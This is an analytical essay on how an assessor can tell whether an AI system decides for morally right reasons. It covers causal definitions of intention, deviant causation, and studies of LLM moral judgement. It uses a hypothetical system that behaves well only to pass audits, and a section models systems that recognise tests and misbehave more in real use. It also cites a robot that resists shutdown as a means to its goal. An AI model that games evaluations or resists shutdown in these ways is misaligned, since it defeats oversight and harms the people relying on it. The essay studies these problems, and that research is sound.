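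Opposing considerations are easy to overlook because they often leave no trace in the output. Suppose a record can include a signed refusal of intensive care, but none of the 2,000 patients signed one. One version of A would respect a refusal, and another never reads that part of the record. Both make the same 1,000 choices on the basis of need, but only the first was sensitive to the patients' wishes. An assessor who didn't know this would credit both with respecting them. A decision-maker can also take a consideration into account and find that others outweigh it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone decides to hoover early in the morning although it will disturb a considerate neighbour. The disturbance isn't her reason for hoovering, but if she gave it some weight, it was part of how she decided.

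Finally, all 2,000 patients might have been adults. If A doesn't recognise the signs of severe illness in children, it responds to need only in adults, and complete knowledge of the 1,000 decisions might not reveal this. B's 940 right choices also depended partly on conditions at one hospital in one year. If ambulances became slow and very sick people started taking taxis, B would do worse without having changed. How far a pattern extends matters most to someone who has to rely on the system, and less for judging whether the system deserves credit, as with Arpaly's fair-weather philanthropist.

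### Defining intention in a causal model

Of these six things, the aim is the hardest to define, and computer scientists have tried to define it exactly. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, start from the idea that an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had it also been certain to cause that outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were sure to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if something else were certain to destroy the car, so he does not intend its destruction.

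The definition builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, which is easier to apply to a single decision. They use a *causal model*, a set of variables with an equation for each that determines its value from the values of others. In slightly simplified notation, an agent who does *a* intends to affect the outcomes *O* if there is a set of outcomes *O′* that includes *O* and satisfies

Σ Pr(*M*, *c*) · *U*(*a*) ≤ max Σ Pr(*M*, *c*) · *U*(*a′*, with *O′* = *o′ₐ*)

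and no smaller set within *O′* satisfies it too. The symbols have these meanings:

- *M* is a causal model, and *c* is a context, which fixes everything the model takes as given, such as how ill each patient is.
- Pr(*M*, *c*) is the probability, in the agent's view before acting, that this model and context are the actual ones. Σ adds up the results over all the combinations the agent considers possible.
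- *a* is what the agent did, and *a′* is an alternative from a reference set, written REF(*a*). "Max" selects the best alternative in that set.
- *o′ₐ* stands for the values that the outcomes in *O′* would have if the agent did *a*.
- *U* is utility, a number for how good the agent finds the resulting state of the world in *M* and *c*.

The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it did. The right side is the utility it would expect from the best alternative if the outcomes in *O′* turned out the same way regardless. If the alternative is then at least as good, the agent intended to bring about those outcomes. The requirement that no smaller set meets this condition excludes side effects such as Alice's car.

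Take a pair in which the first name on the list is the less needy patient. A and C can each either pick by need or pick the first name. Let *T* be 1 if the needier patient gets treatment and 0 if not, and let *P* be 1 if the system passes the audit and 0 if not. The auditor checks only whether the needier patient got treatment, so *P* = *T*. A gets a utility of 10 if *T* = 1, while C gets 10 if *P* = 1, and comparing the patients costs each of them 1. If both systems are certain of all this, there is only one model and context to consider, with a probability of 1. Picking by need is then worth 10 − 1 = 9 to each system. The value of picking the first name depends on what we hold fixed:

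| Held fixed | Picking the first name is worth, to A | Picking the first name is worth, to C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The system passes the audit (*P* = 1) | 0 | 10 |
| The needier patient gets treatment (*T* = 1) | 10 | 10 |

Holding *P* at 1 is like the auditor promising to pass the system whatever it does. For C, picking the first name would then be worth 10, which is more than 9, so C intended to pass the audit. For A, it would still be worth nothing, so A did not intend to pass. Holding *T* at 1 is like a second bed becoming free for the needier patient. Both systems would then do better by picking the first name, so both intended the needier patient to get treatment.

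C counts as intending to help, though this may seem wrong, because Ward and colleagues want intention to include the means to an end. In their example, a robot that has to acquire beans, operate an espresso machine and resist being switched off in order to fetch coffee intends each of these steps. Asking whether the system intended to help the needier patient therefore does not distinguish A from C. The assessor also has to ask whether the system was helping as a means to some further end it intended.

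Ward and colleagues extend the definition from single actions to *policies*, rules that determine what an agent does in each situation. Their condition is

E_π[Σ*U*] ≤ E_π̂[Σ*U* with *Y* = *Y*_π in *W*]

Here π is the policy the agent follows, and π̂ is an alternative from the reference set. Σ*U* is the agent's total utility, and E is its expected value under the policy written beside it. *Y* is a set of outcomes that includes *O*, as *O′* did above, and *Y*_π gives the values those outcomes would have under π. For each outcome in *Y*, *W* lists the settings in which we fix it at its value under π. A setting, written *e*, is what Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call a context. The agent intentionally causes *O* in setting *e* if *W* lists *e* for *O* and removing anything from *Y* or *W* would break the condition.

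The settings matter because a policy chosen for its effects in some cases can have side effects in others. Suppose the auditor checks only half the pairs, and C can't tell which, so it helps the needier patient in every pair. In the unchecked pairs, this doesn't improve C's chances of passing. On this definition, C intentionally helps the needier patient in the checked pairs, but the help is a side effect in the others. A intends to help the needier patient wherever its choice makes a difference.

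The result also depends on how the assessor builds the model. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops before it reaches five others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that if the model has separate variables for the man being hit and the man dying, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model uses a single variable for both, the agent intends his death. Similarly, an assessor who used a single variable for treating the needier patient and passing the audit would find no difference between A and C.

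Mixed motives cause a further problem. Suppose C also values the patient's treatment at 10, so that picking by need is worth 19. If we hold *P* at 1, picking the first name is worth only 10, but if we hold *T* at 1, it is worth 20, because a pass follows from the treatment. The definition then implies that C intends only the treatment, although C values passing the audit as much as before. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same problem with a student who studies for both good grades and a job, and they solve it by adding a variable. Here we could distinguish the patient's recovery, which C values, from the treatment that leads to it. Holding both the recovery and the pass fixed then removes C's motive, but holding either one alone does not, so C intends both.

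The alternatives we compare a decision with can also hide a motive. In another of their examples, someone could save Tom and Jim at the expense of his new shoes, but saves George instead. If we compare this only with saving nobody, he seems to have acted only to save George's life. Comparing it with saving Tom and Jim shows that he also meant to spare his shoes. An assessor who compared a system's choice only with picking the first name could miss a bad reason for passing over a better option.

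In practice nobody can look up what a system values, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of the definition: a system intended an outcome if its behaviour changes once we guarantee that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always does what is best by its own utilities, whatever we change, and keeps to a policy only while that policy is strictly better than the alternative. The second condition matters for C. If comparing the patients took no effort, a guaranteed pass would make C's two options equally good. C might then keep picking by need, and its behaviour would not reveal that its only aim had been to pass.

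### When the right consideration works in the wrong way

In an example of Davidson's, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. Having a reason to let go causes him to let go, but he doesn't let go *for* that reason. Philosophers call this *deviant causation*. As Brewer puts it, the climber's letting go does not depend on his reasons "in the right way".

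The same thing can happen with a good consideration. Suppose that in a fourth system, D, a critically ill patient's readings trigger so many warnings that the program crashes while it has that patient's file open. A backup program then gives the bed to whichever patient's file was open. Medical need causes D's choice, and if the two patients swapped conditions, D would usually switch, just as A does. But the patient's need never counted in favour of giving her the bed. So the assessor has to know how a feature changed the output, as well as that it changed the output in the right direction.

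Philosophers have proposed several ways to rule out such cases. Some require the intention to be the immediate cause of the act, which excludes the climber because his nerves came in between. This is hard to apply to software, where thousands of steps come between any input and the output. Others require the act to be sensitive to what needs doing. The climber fails this test because he would not have loosened his grip differently if the rope had been sticky. D also fails, because if neither patient is critically ill, the program doesn't crash and D no longer responds to which of them is worse off. Harry Frankfurt requires the agent to guide the behaviour while it is going on. A would meet this condition if it changed its choice when new test results arrived before the staff had moved anyone.

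Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat the climber differently. On their definition, a person acts intentionally only if they have at least two options, and by the time the climber's grip gave way he had only one. This gives the right result, that he didn't let go intentionally, but the assessor must already understand what went wrong to decide that holding on was no longer an option.

Their definition works better for the case of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan makes him so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Given what Louis believed, he would have preferred not to run over the pedestrian, so by their definition he did not do it intentionally.

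Davidson thought it hopeless to spell out what it means for a reason to cause an action "in the right way", and Keil defends him in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* If they are right, no list of requirements can replace the assessor's judgment about how a consideration led to a decision. She can still tell, without a complete definition, that a consideration that led to a decision by way of a crash did so in the wrong way. To do that, she needs a description of what happened between the input and the output, which she may be able to get by intervening on the system's internal states.

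A decision can also lead to the intended result by accident. In another of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man wanted his victim dead and caused the death, but he did not kill him intentionally. Suppose A picks the needier patient and its message to the ward gets lost, but a porter brings that patient to intensive care by mistake. A still decided on the right basis, but it should not get credit for the patient's arrival there.

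### How the requirements vary with the moral theory

The six requirements fit Markovits's view of moral worth most closely. A Kantian also needs to know the principle on which the agent acted, which Kant calls a *maxim*. It covers what the agent does, in which circumstances and to what end. A's principle might be to give the bed to whoever needs it most so that they get treatment, and C's might be to give it to whoever the auditor would choose so as to pass. Since Kant requires the motive of duty, a Kantian would also ask whether A follows its principle because morality demands it. If A cares only about the patients, it fails this test but passes Markovits's.

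For a virtue ethicist, even complete knowledge of one decision is not enough. Aristotle held that to act virtuously, a person must choose the act for its own sake and from a firm and lasting character. The assessor must therefore know whether the pattern holds in other cases, which mattered less for crediting a single decision, and how long it will last. People's characters usually change slowly, but a developer can retrain A overnight, and the new version may have a different disposition under the same name.

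Some theories require the assessor to know what role a harm played in the decision. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, an act with both good and bad effects is permissible only if the good outweighs the bad and the agent intends the good effects but does not intend the bad ones, either as an end or as a means. The patient who doesn't get the bed may die. A does not intend this, since it would choose the same patient even if the other were certain to survive. A system that passed over a patient to free her organs for transplants would intend her death as a means. Anyone who accepts the doctrine would have to distinguish these systems, even if both gave the bed to the same patient.

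A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, may need to know a system's reasons only to predict what it will do. While C expects audits, it is the better choice, because it makes no mistakes and B makes 60 in every 1,000 pairs. If C learned that the audits had stopped, it would pick the first name on the list and make about 500 mistakes in every 1,000 pairs, while B would continue as before. If all mistakes are equally bad, C does better than B only if it expects an audit in more than 88 per cent of pairs. The consequentialist need not decide whether C deserves credit, but she could not have predicted its mistakes without knowing its aim.

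Moral theories also disagree about which features are right-making, and this can change the verdict on A. A utilitarian would probably want the bed to go to the patient who would benefit most from it. That is often the needier patient, but some patients are too ill for intensive care to help. On this view, medical need is itself a proxy for benefit, and A makes the same kind of mistake as B, though probably less often.

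## How much can behaviour show about a system's reasons?

An assessor who cannot look inside a system can still change its inputs and see whether its decisions change. Suppose a manager promotes Anna and cites her sales figures. To find out whether the figures decided it, we would need to rerun the decision with the same figures under another name, and then with worse figures under Anna's name. We can't do this with a manager, who would remember the first file. But we can give a model that keeps no memory between conversations the same case a thousand times, changing one detail each time.

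A behavioural test of reasons changes one consideration, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the system's conduct follows what matters morally. The assessor has to include morally relevant changes to detect a system that always gives the same answer, and irrelevant changes to detect one that reacts to everything.

Most tests of language models' ethics compare the model's judgments with a reference answer, such as the majority view of a group of people. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate how well these models handle moral questions, and 52 of them used this method. It doesn't show the reasons behind a judgment, just as comparing the prices of Kant's shopkeeper with fair ones doesn't show why he charges them. Only 23 of the papers tested whether the model could weigh the morally relevant features of a case. Almost all used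 cases in which somebody had already picked out the facts that mattered.

### The fruit-pickers

One way to find out why someone helps is to make helping harder or less rewarding and see whether they continue. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind study, starts with a charity volunteer who may only want to impress a date. Asking him is unreliable, because he may lie or not know. But the charity can send his date to work elsewhere, or lengthen his shifts, and see whether he keeps coming. The researchers expect such changes to discourage someone who acts for a moral reason less than someone who acts for another reason. Psychologists measure motivation in animals in a similar way, by requiring more responses for each reward, such as 2, then 4, 8 and 16, until the animal gives up.

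Mao and colleagues built a simple two-dimensional world in which two software agents pick fruit. The tall agent can reach trees and shrubs and eat any fruit. The short agent can reach only shrubs, fails in 70 per cent of its attempts to grasp a fruit, and can digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent cannot see which fruit is yellow, so the short agent has to show its goal by trying to pick the fruit. Helping meant that the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked it and dropped it, and the short agent ate it.

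The researchers put a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit, so that a tall agent had to cross it to help and had nothing to eat on the way. A tall agent whose only goal was to eat could stay among the red fruit. The wider the desert, the longer an agent had to go without food to help.

Both agents learned by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. The short agent's reward came only from the fruit it ate. The tall agent's reward at each step was

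r′ = r − β · max(R_tall − R_short, 0)

Here *r* is the reward for whatever the tall agent has just eaten, and *R* is a running total of what each agent has eaten recently. At every step, the old total is multiplied by 0.975 before any new fruit is added, so a fruit counts for half as much after about 27 steps. The "max" means that the tall agent loses reward only while it is ahead, and the weight β sets how much it loses. If the totals were 10 and 4, a tall agent with a β of 0.75 would lose 4.5, and one with a β of 0.25 would lose 1.5. Economists call this dislike of being better off than others *advantageous inequity aversion*.

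Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, on deserts between 0 and 15 units wide. They then tested the agents on widths of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20. Many of these widths were new to the agents, and three were larger than any in training. As the desert widened, the 0.75 agent consistently helped more than the 0.5 agent, and the 0.25 agent stopped helping. Someone who didn't know the weights could have ranked the agents by weight just by watching them.

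Even so, Mao and colleagues drew no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition. An agent might keep crossing the desert because it is bad at adjusting to costs of any kind. They had therefore set two conditions for concluding that one agent acts more morally than another. It must be less sensitive to the cost of helping but still adapt to costs when doing something morally neutral. They never tested the second condition. They also doubted that their agents would behave differently if the short agent were gone. A tall agent that kept carrying fruit across the desert with nobody to receive it would be acting out of habit, not for a moral reason.

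Running the control would have ruled out general inflexibility, but other explanations would remain. The penalty depends on the gap between the two totals, and the tall agent can also shrink the gap by eating less. So its training favoured equality, which is not quite the same as the short agent's welfare. Making an act more burdensome also tests how strong a motive is better than it tests what the motive is. A sufficiently infatuated volunteer would work very long shifts as long as his date was there. Arpaly's fair-weather philanthropist would do badly on such a test, although she gives for good reasons.

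### Moral performance and moral competence

Language models raise a problem that the fruit-pickers did not, because developers train them on much of what people have written about morality. In a February 2026 paper in *Nature* that addresses this problem, Julia Haas, one of the researchers behind the fruit-pickers, and her colleagues distinguish *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, they think evidence of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when many people use it. May does not believe that current systems have this competence, though he thinks future ones might.

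*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises what Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*: it is hard to tell whether a language model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Similarly, a student who has memorised the answers to old exam papers can get full marks on them without understanding the subject. A famous dilemma such as the trolley problem is therefore a poor test, because the training data contain both the dilemma and decades of commentary on it. Haas and colleagues recommend questions that are unlikely to be in the training data. UAB Reporter mentions one of theirs, which involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

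Testing a model on new questions is not enough, because its answers can also depend on how a question is asked. Haas and colleagues describe a case in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a brief reply. They want evaluators to repeat each scenario in different words and formats, and to vary both the details that matter and those that don't. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not if the lie protects a surprise party. A competent model should change its verdict when the party is added, but not when the lie is moved from a Monday to a Tuesday.

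A model that fails a moral test may lack moral competence, or it may have misunderstood the task, so bad results need to be interpreted as carefully as good ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of false-belief tests, which check whether someone can work out that another person is mistaken. A model that has only learned to continue text may fail because it can't answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to different continuations may favour the right answer. Researchers often give human participants instructions and practice rounds before a test, but frequently give models neither.

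### Changes that should make no difference

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tried such changes on a large scale. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another model rewrote the posts, and four language models judged who was at fault in the originals and in the rewritten versions.

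Trivial changes, such as removing a sentence or altering a detail like the weather, changed the verdict in 7.5 per cent of cases. Most of this was probably chance, since the models' verdicts varied in 4 to 13 per cent of cases even when nothing had changed. But changing the point of view, for example from "I" to "the main person", changed the verdict in 24.3 per cent of cases.

The format of the question mattered even more. In a smaller sample, van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied whether a model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, where the instructions appeared, and whether there were any instructions at all. Only 35.7 per cent of verdicts were the same in all three formats they compared. This figure may exaggerate the problem, because models without instructions wrote free-form advice, which another model had to sort into five categories. Two people who sorted a sample of that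 advice agreed only 66 per cent of the time. But the formats with instructions still led to the same verdict only 67.6 per cent of the time. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that a smaller change, relabelling the items in dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare, could change the conclusions about which values a model favoured.

These results count against a model only if the changes were irrelevant. The weather is clearly irrelevant, but the point of view may not be, because people describing their own quarrels tend to flatter themselves, and a careful reader might trust a neutral narrator more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that the point of view can change what a model infers about the situation. They also tested adding an admission such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", which many people would count as evidence about who was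 at fault. So the assessor needs a view about what matters morally before she can design the test. If a model's verdicts depend on whether the explanation comes first, however, it can't be defended on the grounds that the change was morally relevant.

Models may be better at noticing what matters morally than at giving consistent verdicts. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), eight models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. When the researchers added irrelevant noise, the models often listed more or fewer features, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. This is encouraging evidence that models can recognise moral considerations, but a model can list a consideration without using it. The researchers add that such a test is better at detecting failures than at certifying success.

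### Consistency without an answer key

People disagree about many moral questions, so agreement with a reference answer is a doubtful standard even for performance. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, propose to test whether a system's choices are consistent with one another, whatever answers it gives. They put nine models in charge of three simulated tasks. In one, an agent that monitors pollution detects a leak at a factory. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but an engineer asks it to intervene at once. In another, the agent must decide whether to recommend a more expensive contract to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer of a financial service asks what it does with her data, and the agent can answer directly or refer her to the privacy policy.

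Both choices are defensible in each case. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of every scenario and raised the stakes in five steps, for instance from a contained leak to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby school. They ran each combination 100 times and recorded the share of runs, *p*, in which the model took a particular action, such as intervening. From these shares they calculated how far the model met four conditions:

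- *Stability* is S = 1 − √(V / 0.3). V measures how much *p* varies between paraphrases, after a correction for chance. It reaches its maximum of 0.3 if two of the paraphrases always lead to the action and the other three never do.
- *Monotonicity* is roughly M = N / T. N is the difference in *p* between the lowest and highest stakes, and T is the sum of all the changes along the way. If *p* goes from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, then N is 0.6, T is 0.8 and M is 0.75. A model that never changes its choice scores 1.
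- *Decisiveness* is D = 1 − 4 × the average of *p*(1 − *p*). It is 0 if the model might as well toss a coin and 1 if it always does the same thing at each level.
- *Pareto viability* is P = 2*c* − 1. For this, the researchers added information that settled the dilemma, so that everyone involved wanted the same option and every authority permitted it. The share of runs in which the model chose that option is *c*.

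The overall score is the fourth root of S × M × D × P, with a negative P counted as 0. A model that always intervened would score 1 on the first three conditions. But it would be right in only half of the settled cases, so P and the overall score would both be 0.

No model met all four conditions in all three scenarios. The models' overall scores, averaged over the scenarios, ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. In the worst case, a model took the action 99 percentage points more often under one paraphrase than under another at the same level of stakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the privacy question, so doing well in one scenario did not guarantee doing well in another. Three scripted scenarios are too few to rank the models, as Libert and colleagues acknowledge, but they are enough to show that results from a single wording can be very misleading.

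They offer two explanations of the instability. The models may have settled dispositions that the wording partly hides, in which case better training could remove the errors. Or the models may have no settled dispositions and simply decide in a way that depends on the wording. Libert and colleagues' results fit both explanations. If the second is right, it is a mistake to look for *the* consideration on which such a model decides, because a paraphrase may change the answer.

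High scores are hard to interpret too. On the privacy question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave the customer the details, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's preference for restraint 85 to 90 per cent of the time, yet they scored 0.81 and 0.80. Libert and colleagues intended this, since they did not want to decide which principle was better. But a firm rule with the right exceptions scores well whatever it is based on. Several models did very well on the leak by deferring to the engineer no matter how high the stakes were. They might have trusted the engineer's judgment about the harm or just done what the last person asked.

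*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency in another way. If a model judges that hurting someone is worse than betraying a friend, and that betraying a friend is worse than defying a teacher, it should judge that hurting someone is worse than defying a teacher. This property is called *transitivity*. If a model's choices lack it, the model can't have made them all by applying a single ranking from worst to least bad. Wasson and colleagues asked five models to compare violations of seven moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty. They used six sets of examples of different severity and presented each set in two orders, giving 60 sets of choices.

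In 36 of the 60, a single ranking fitted the model's more likely choice in each pair. Only 8 had a probability of at least 90 per cent for that choice in every pair. Swapping which option came first changed the ranking, or where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation before the swap and second from the bottom after it.

Averaging hid all this. When Wasson and colleagues combined each model's answers across all its sets, four of the five models appeared to have stable and very similar rankings, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the combined ranking did not match the ranking from any single set. An assessor who saw only the averages might have credited these models with principles they never applied. However, the models had to answer without first reasoning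 step by step, and such reasoning might have changed their choices. People's moral judgments also sometimes depend on the order of the options.

### Different reasons, same behaviour

Perfectly transitive choices would not prove that a model ranks moral values, since a process with no moral content could produce the same ranking. Wasson and colleagues therefore treat transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of moral competence. Every behavioural test has the same limit, because different bases for a decision can produce the same behaviour in every case tested.

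Judging a system's reasons from its behaviour is difficult partly because there are so many cases to test. Suppose an application has 20 features that can each be present or absent. Changing one feature at a time takes 21 cases, including the original, but trying every combination takes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A model that penalises applicants for an accent only if they are also over 50 and live in a certain district would look fair in most of the 21 cases, and perhaps in all. Real applications also contain free text, which has no fixed list of features.

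Testing more cases sometimes reveals that two systems decide on different bases, as 60 of the hospital's 1,000 pairs did for systems A and B. But two systems can also agree in every possible case. Suppose one program works out each verdict by weighing the harm to everyone involved, while another looks up the same verdict in a vast table that covers every possible input. No behavioural test could tell them apart. The difference doesn't matter for predicting their outputs, but it does for judging whether the verdicts were based on the harm, because only the first program weighs it.

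### When a system recognises the test

Testing more cases does not help much if the system can tell that they are tests. When an assessor compares two versions of a scenario that differ in only one respect, any sign that it is a test appears in both. Such comparisons would therefore not expose a system like the hospital's C, which chose well only because it expected an audit.

A system that can recognise tests may misbehave much more often in use than in testing. Suppose it recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in one in 20 of the cases it takes to be real. It will then misbehave in one test in 200, and an assessor who runs 200 tests has a 37 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the system takes all its real cases to be real, it will misbehave in one in 20 of them, which is ten times the rate in testing.

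Libert and colleagues' results show how hard it is to rule out that a model has recognised a test. They ran seven models through a scenario, published by other researchers in 2024, in which an AI agent can trade on inside information. Each model faced it 3,300 times, with varying amounts of randomness in its answers. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused practically every time, while Mistral Small 3.2 made the illegal trade in 59 to 76 per cent of runs. The three models that refused may be unwilling to trade on inside information in general, or they may have learned to refuse this scenario or others like it, since it was already public. The refusal rate does not show which explanation is correct. To measure recognition directly, one could mix records of tests with records of real use and see how often a model can tell which is which. This would show only whether the model can recognise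 tests, not whether it behaves differently when it does.

Some tests are designed to give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) describes a design in which a model decides a dilemma about a person under three conditions: it is told nothing about the person's demographic group, it is given an explicit label, or it is given a logic puzzle from which it can work out the group. The label may hint that the test is about discrimination, while the puzzle conveys the same fact less openly. If a model treats groups equally when it sees the label but not when it has to infer the group, its fairness depended on the label. But the puzzle also makes the task harder, so the assessor must check that the model solved it.

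Researchers can also guard against memorised answers by using new material. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, for example, chose posts from early 2025 to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. This helps less against a system that recognises tests by their style, because a new scenario may be just as tidy as the old ones. Assessors can remove the features that reveal a test only if they know what those features are.

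### What an assessor can learn from behaviour

Of the six things an assessor needs to know, behaviour best shows which features changed the output and how much weight each had. She can vary the features separately and together, and repeat each case until chance is no longer a plausible explanation. She can also test whether a system registers opposing considerations by adding some, such as a patient's refusal of treatment, to cases that lacked them, though she can only test for those she thinks of adding.

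It is harder to learn what a system believed the facts to be, because its output depends on both its information and its aims. If a tall agent walks past a fruit that a short agent has failed to pick, it may not care about helping, or it may not have understood the short agent's signal. Telling the tall agent plainly what is needed can help to separate these explanations. If it still doesn't help, ignorance becomes less likely.

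Testing a sample of cases can show how far a pattern in a system's behaviour extends, but the sample should resemble the cases the system will face. Gemini's scores on the leak and the privacy question show that inferring one from the other is risky. No number of cases can show whether the features that influence a system make an action right or are only proxies for those that do, and outputs alone can't show whether a consideration influenced the system in the right way.

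Behaviour can reveal an aim if the assessor can make that aim pointless to pursue. If a volunteer quits as soon as his date goes home, he probably came to impress her. If he stays, that explanation becomes less likely, but he may still hope the other volunteers will tell her how hard he worked. To rule that out too, the charity would have to think of the possibility and then convince him that she would never hear about his work.

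## Can a system's own account of its reasons be trusted?

The charity could also ask the volunteer why he comes. His answer may be unreliable, but it might reveal a motive that nobody had thought to test for. Asking a language model is even easier, since it will explain any decision immediately and at any length.

An explanation can succeed by stating good reasons, by stating the reasons that actually produced the decision, or both. Kant's shopkeeper charges fair prices because cheating is bad for business. If a customer asked him why his prices are fair, he might talk about honesty and the trust of children. Those are good reasons to charge fair prices, but they aren't his. His explanation would be more accurate if he cited the business reason, even though it is a worse reason.

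### Stating good reasons

People who write test cases about ethics usually make them easier to answer by leaving out irrelevant details, using morally loaded words such as "steal" or "save", and asking which of two options is right. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how well models do without this help. They asked six language models to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weight them, explain why each one matters, reach a conclusion and name any further information they would want. Members of the public answered the same questions. In each of two experiments, nearly 600 other people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one.

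The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four. The second used 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded words and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features. All six models still did about as well as the public at explaining why features matter and drawing conclusions.

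The drop was modest. Kilov and colleagues gave each system a rating, and if two ratings differ by *d*, the chance that an assessor prefers the higher-rated answer is 1 / (1 + e^−*d*). Claude's rating for identifying features was 0.35 below the public's, so an assessor would still prefer its answer about 41 per cent of the time. The comparison also favoured the humans, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. Professional philosophers did no better than the public. This may be because noticing what matters is a common skill, or because assessors without training in ethics did not recognise the better answers.

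For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 people with a background in moral philosophy wrote checklists, called rubrics, for 1,000 dilemmas. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria, each weighted from −3 to +3. In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the user asks whether to force it down. A rubric for this might give +2 for considering the friend's feelings, +1 for suggesting a polite way to decline, and −2 for recommending a lie about an allergy. Reasoning that did only the first of these would score 4 out of 5, with 2 points for considering the friend's feelings and 2 for not recommending the lie. Another language model marked the reasoning.

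On average, models satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful or illegal advice. They did worst at explaining how competing considerations bear on one another, satisfying 48 per cent of those criteria. (These are averages of the results for individual models; the paper's text gives 77.5 and 41.5 per cent.) On the second measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27 per cent and Qwen3-235B 65 per cent. Some of this gap may arise because Chiu and colleagues graded the reasoning that models write before they answer, which for closed models is usually a summary that may leave things out.

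Good reasoning can score low on such rubrics. To check the rubrics, Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write high-quality reasoning for 30 of the cases. Two sets of these answers, arguing for opposite conclusions, averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of a possible 1. A good answer can evidently leave out much of what another expert would have included.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark underestimates the models. The experts wrote rubrics listing everything a good analysis should cover, while the models had to write an analysis, which need not cover everything. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics too. Those from three frontier models included 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the experts' content, although the same models' analyses scored only 68 to 72 per cent.

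Zhu and Lazar also found fault with the experts' criteria. Many combined several demands, such as that a solution be both "suitable and humane", or required one particular line of argument. After Zhu and Lazar had language models rewrite the 44 per cent of criteria that broke the benchmark's own rule against being too specific, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

Both results call for some caution. The rewritten criteria are easier to meet and hardly distinguish between models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 per cent, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. The rubric-writing task has the same weakness, since even Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81 per cent of the experts' content. A model might achieve this by listing considerations that matter in most dilemmas, such as who might get hurt, without paying much attention to the particular case.

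The three studies reach different conclusions largely because they set different tasks. Suppose a family sends the charity a three-page letter that mentions in passing that the children sleep in their coats. Kilov and colleagues' second experiment tests whether a model notices the coats. *MoReBench* tests whether the model's reasoning about the family covers the points an expert would raise. Zhu and Lazar test whether the model can list what any good assessment of the family should consider. A model could include "living conditions" in that list and still fail to notice the coats when reading the letter.

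The results are therefore compatible. Current models can identify much of what matters morally, but their advice includes only part of it, and several models from 2024 and early 2025 missed some of it in cluttered cases. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model may write good rubrics and still do badly in messier situations, and they leave open whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

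### Planting a cue

A *chain of thought* is text in which a model works through a problem step by step before it answers. Developers use reinforcement learning to train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought, because this improves their answers. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so the chain can affect the answer, while a justification written after the answer cannot. But the model can also draw directly on anything in the question, whether or not the chain mentions it.

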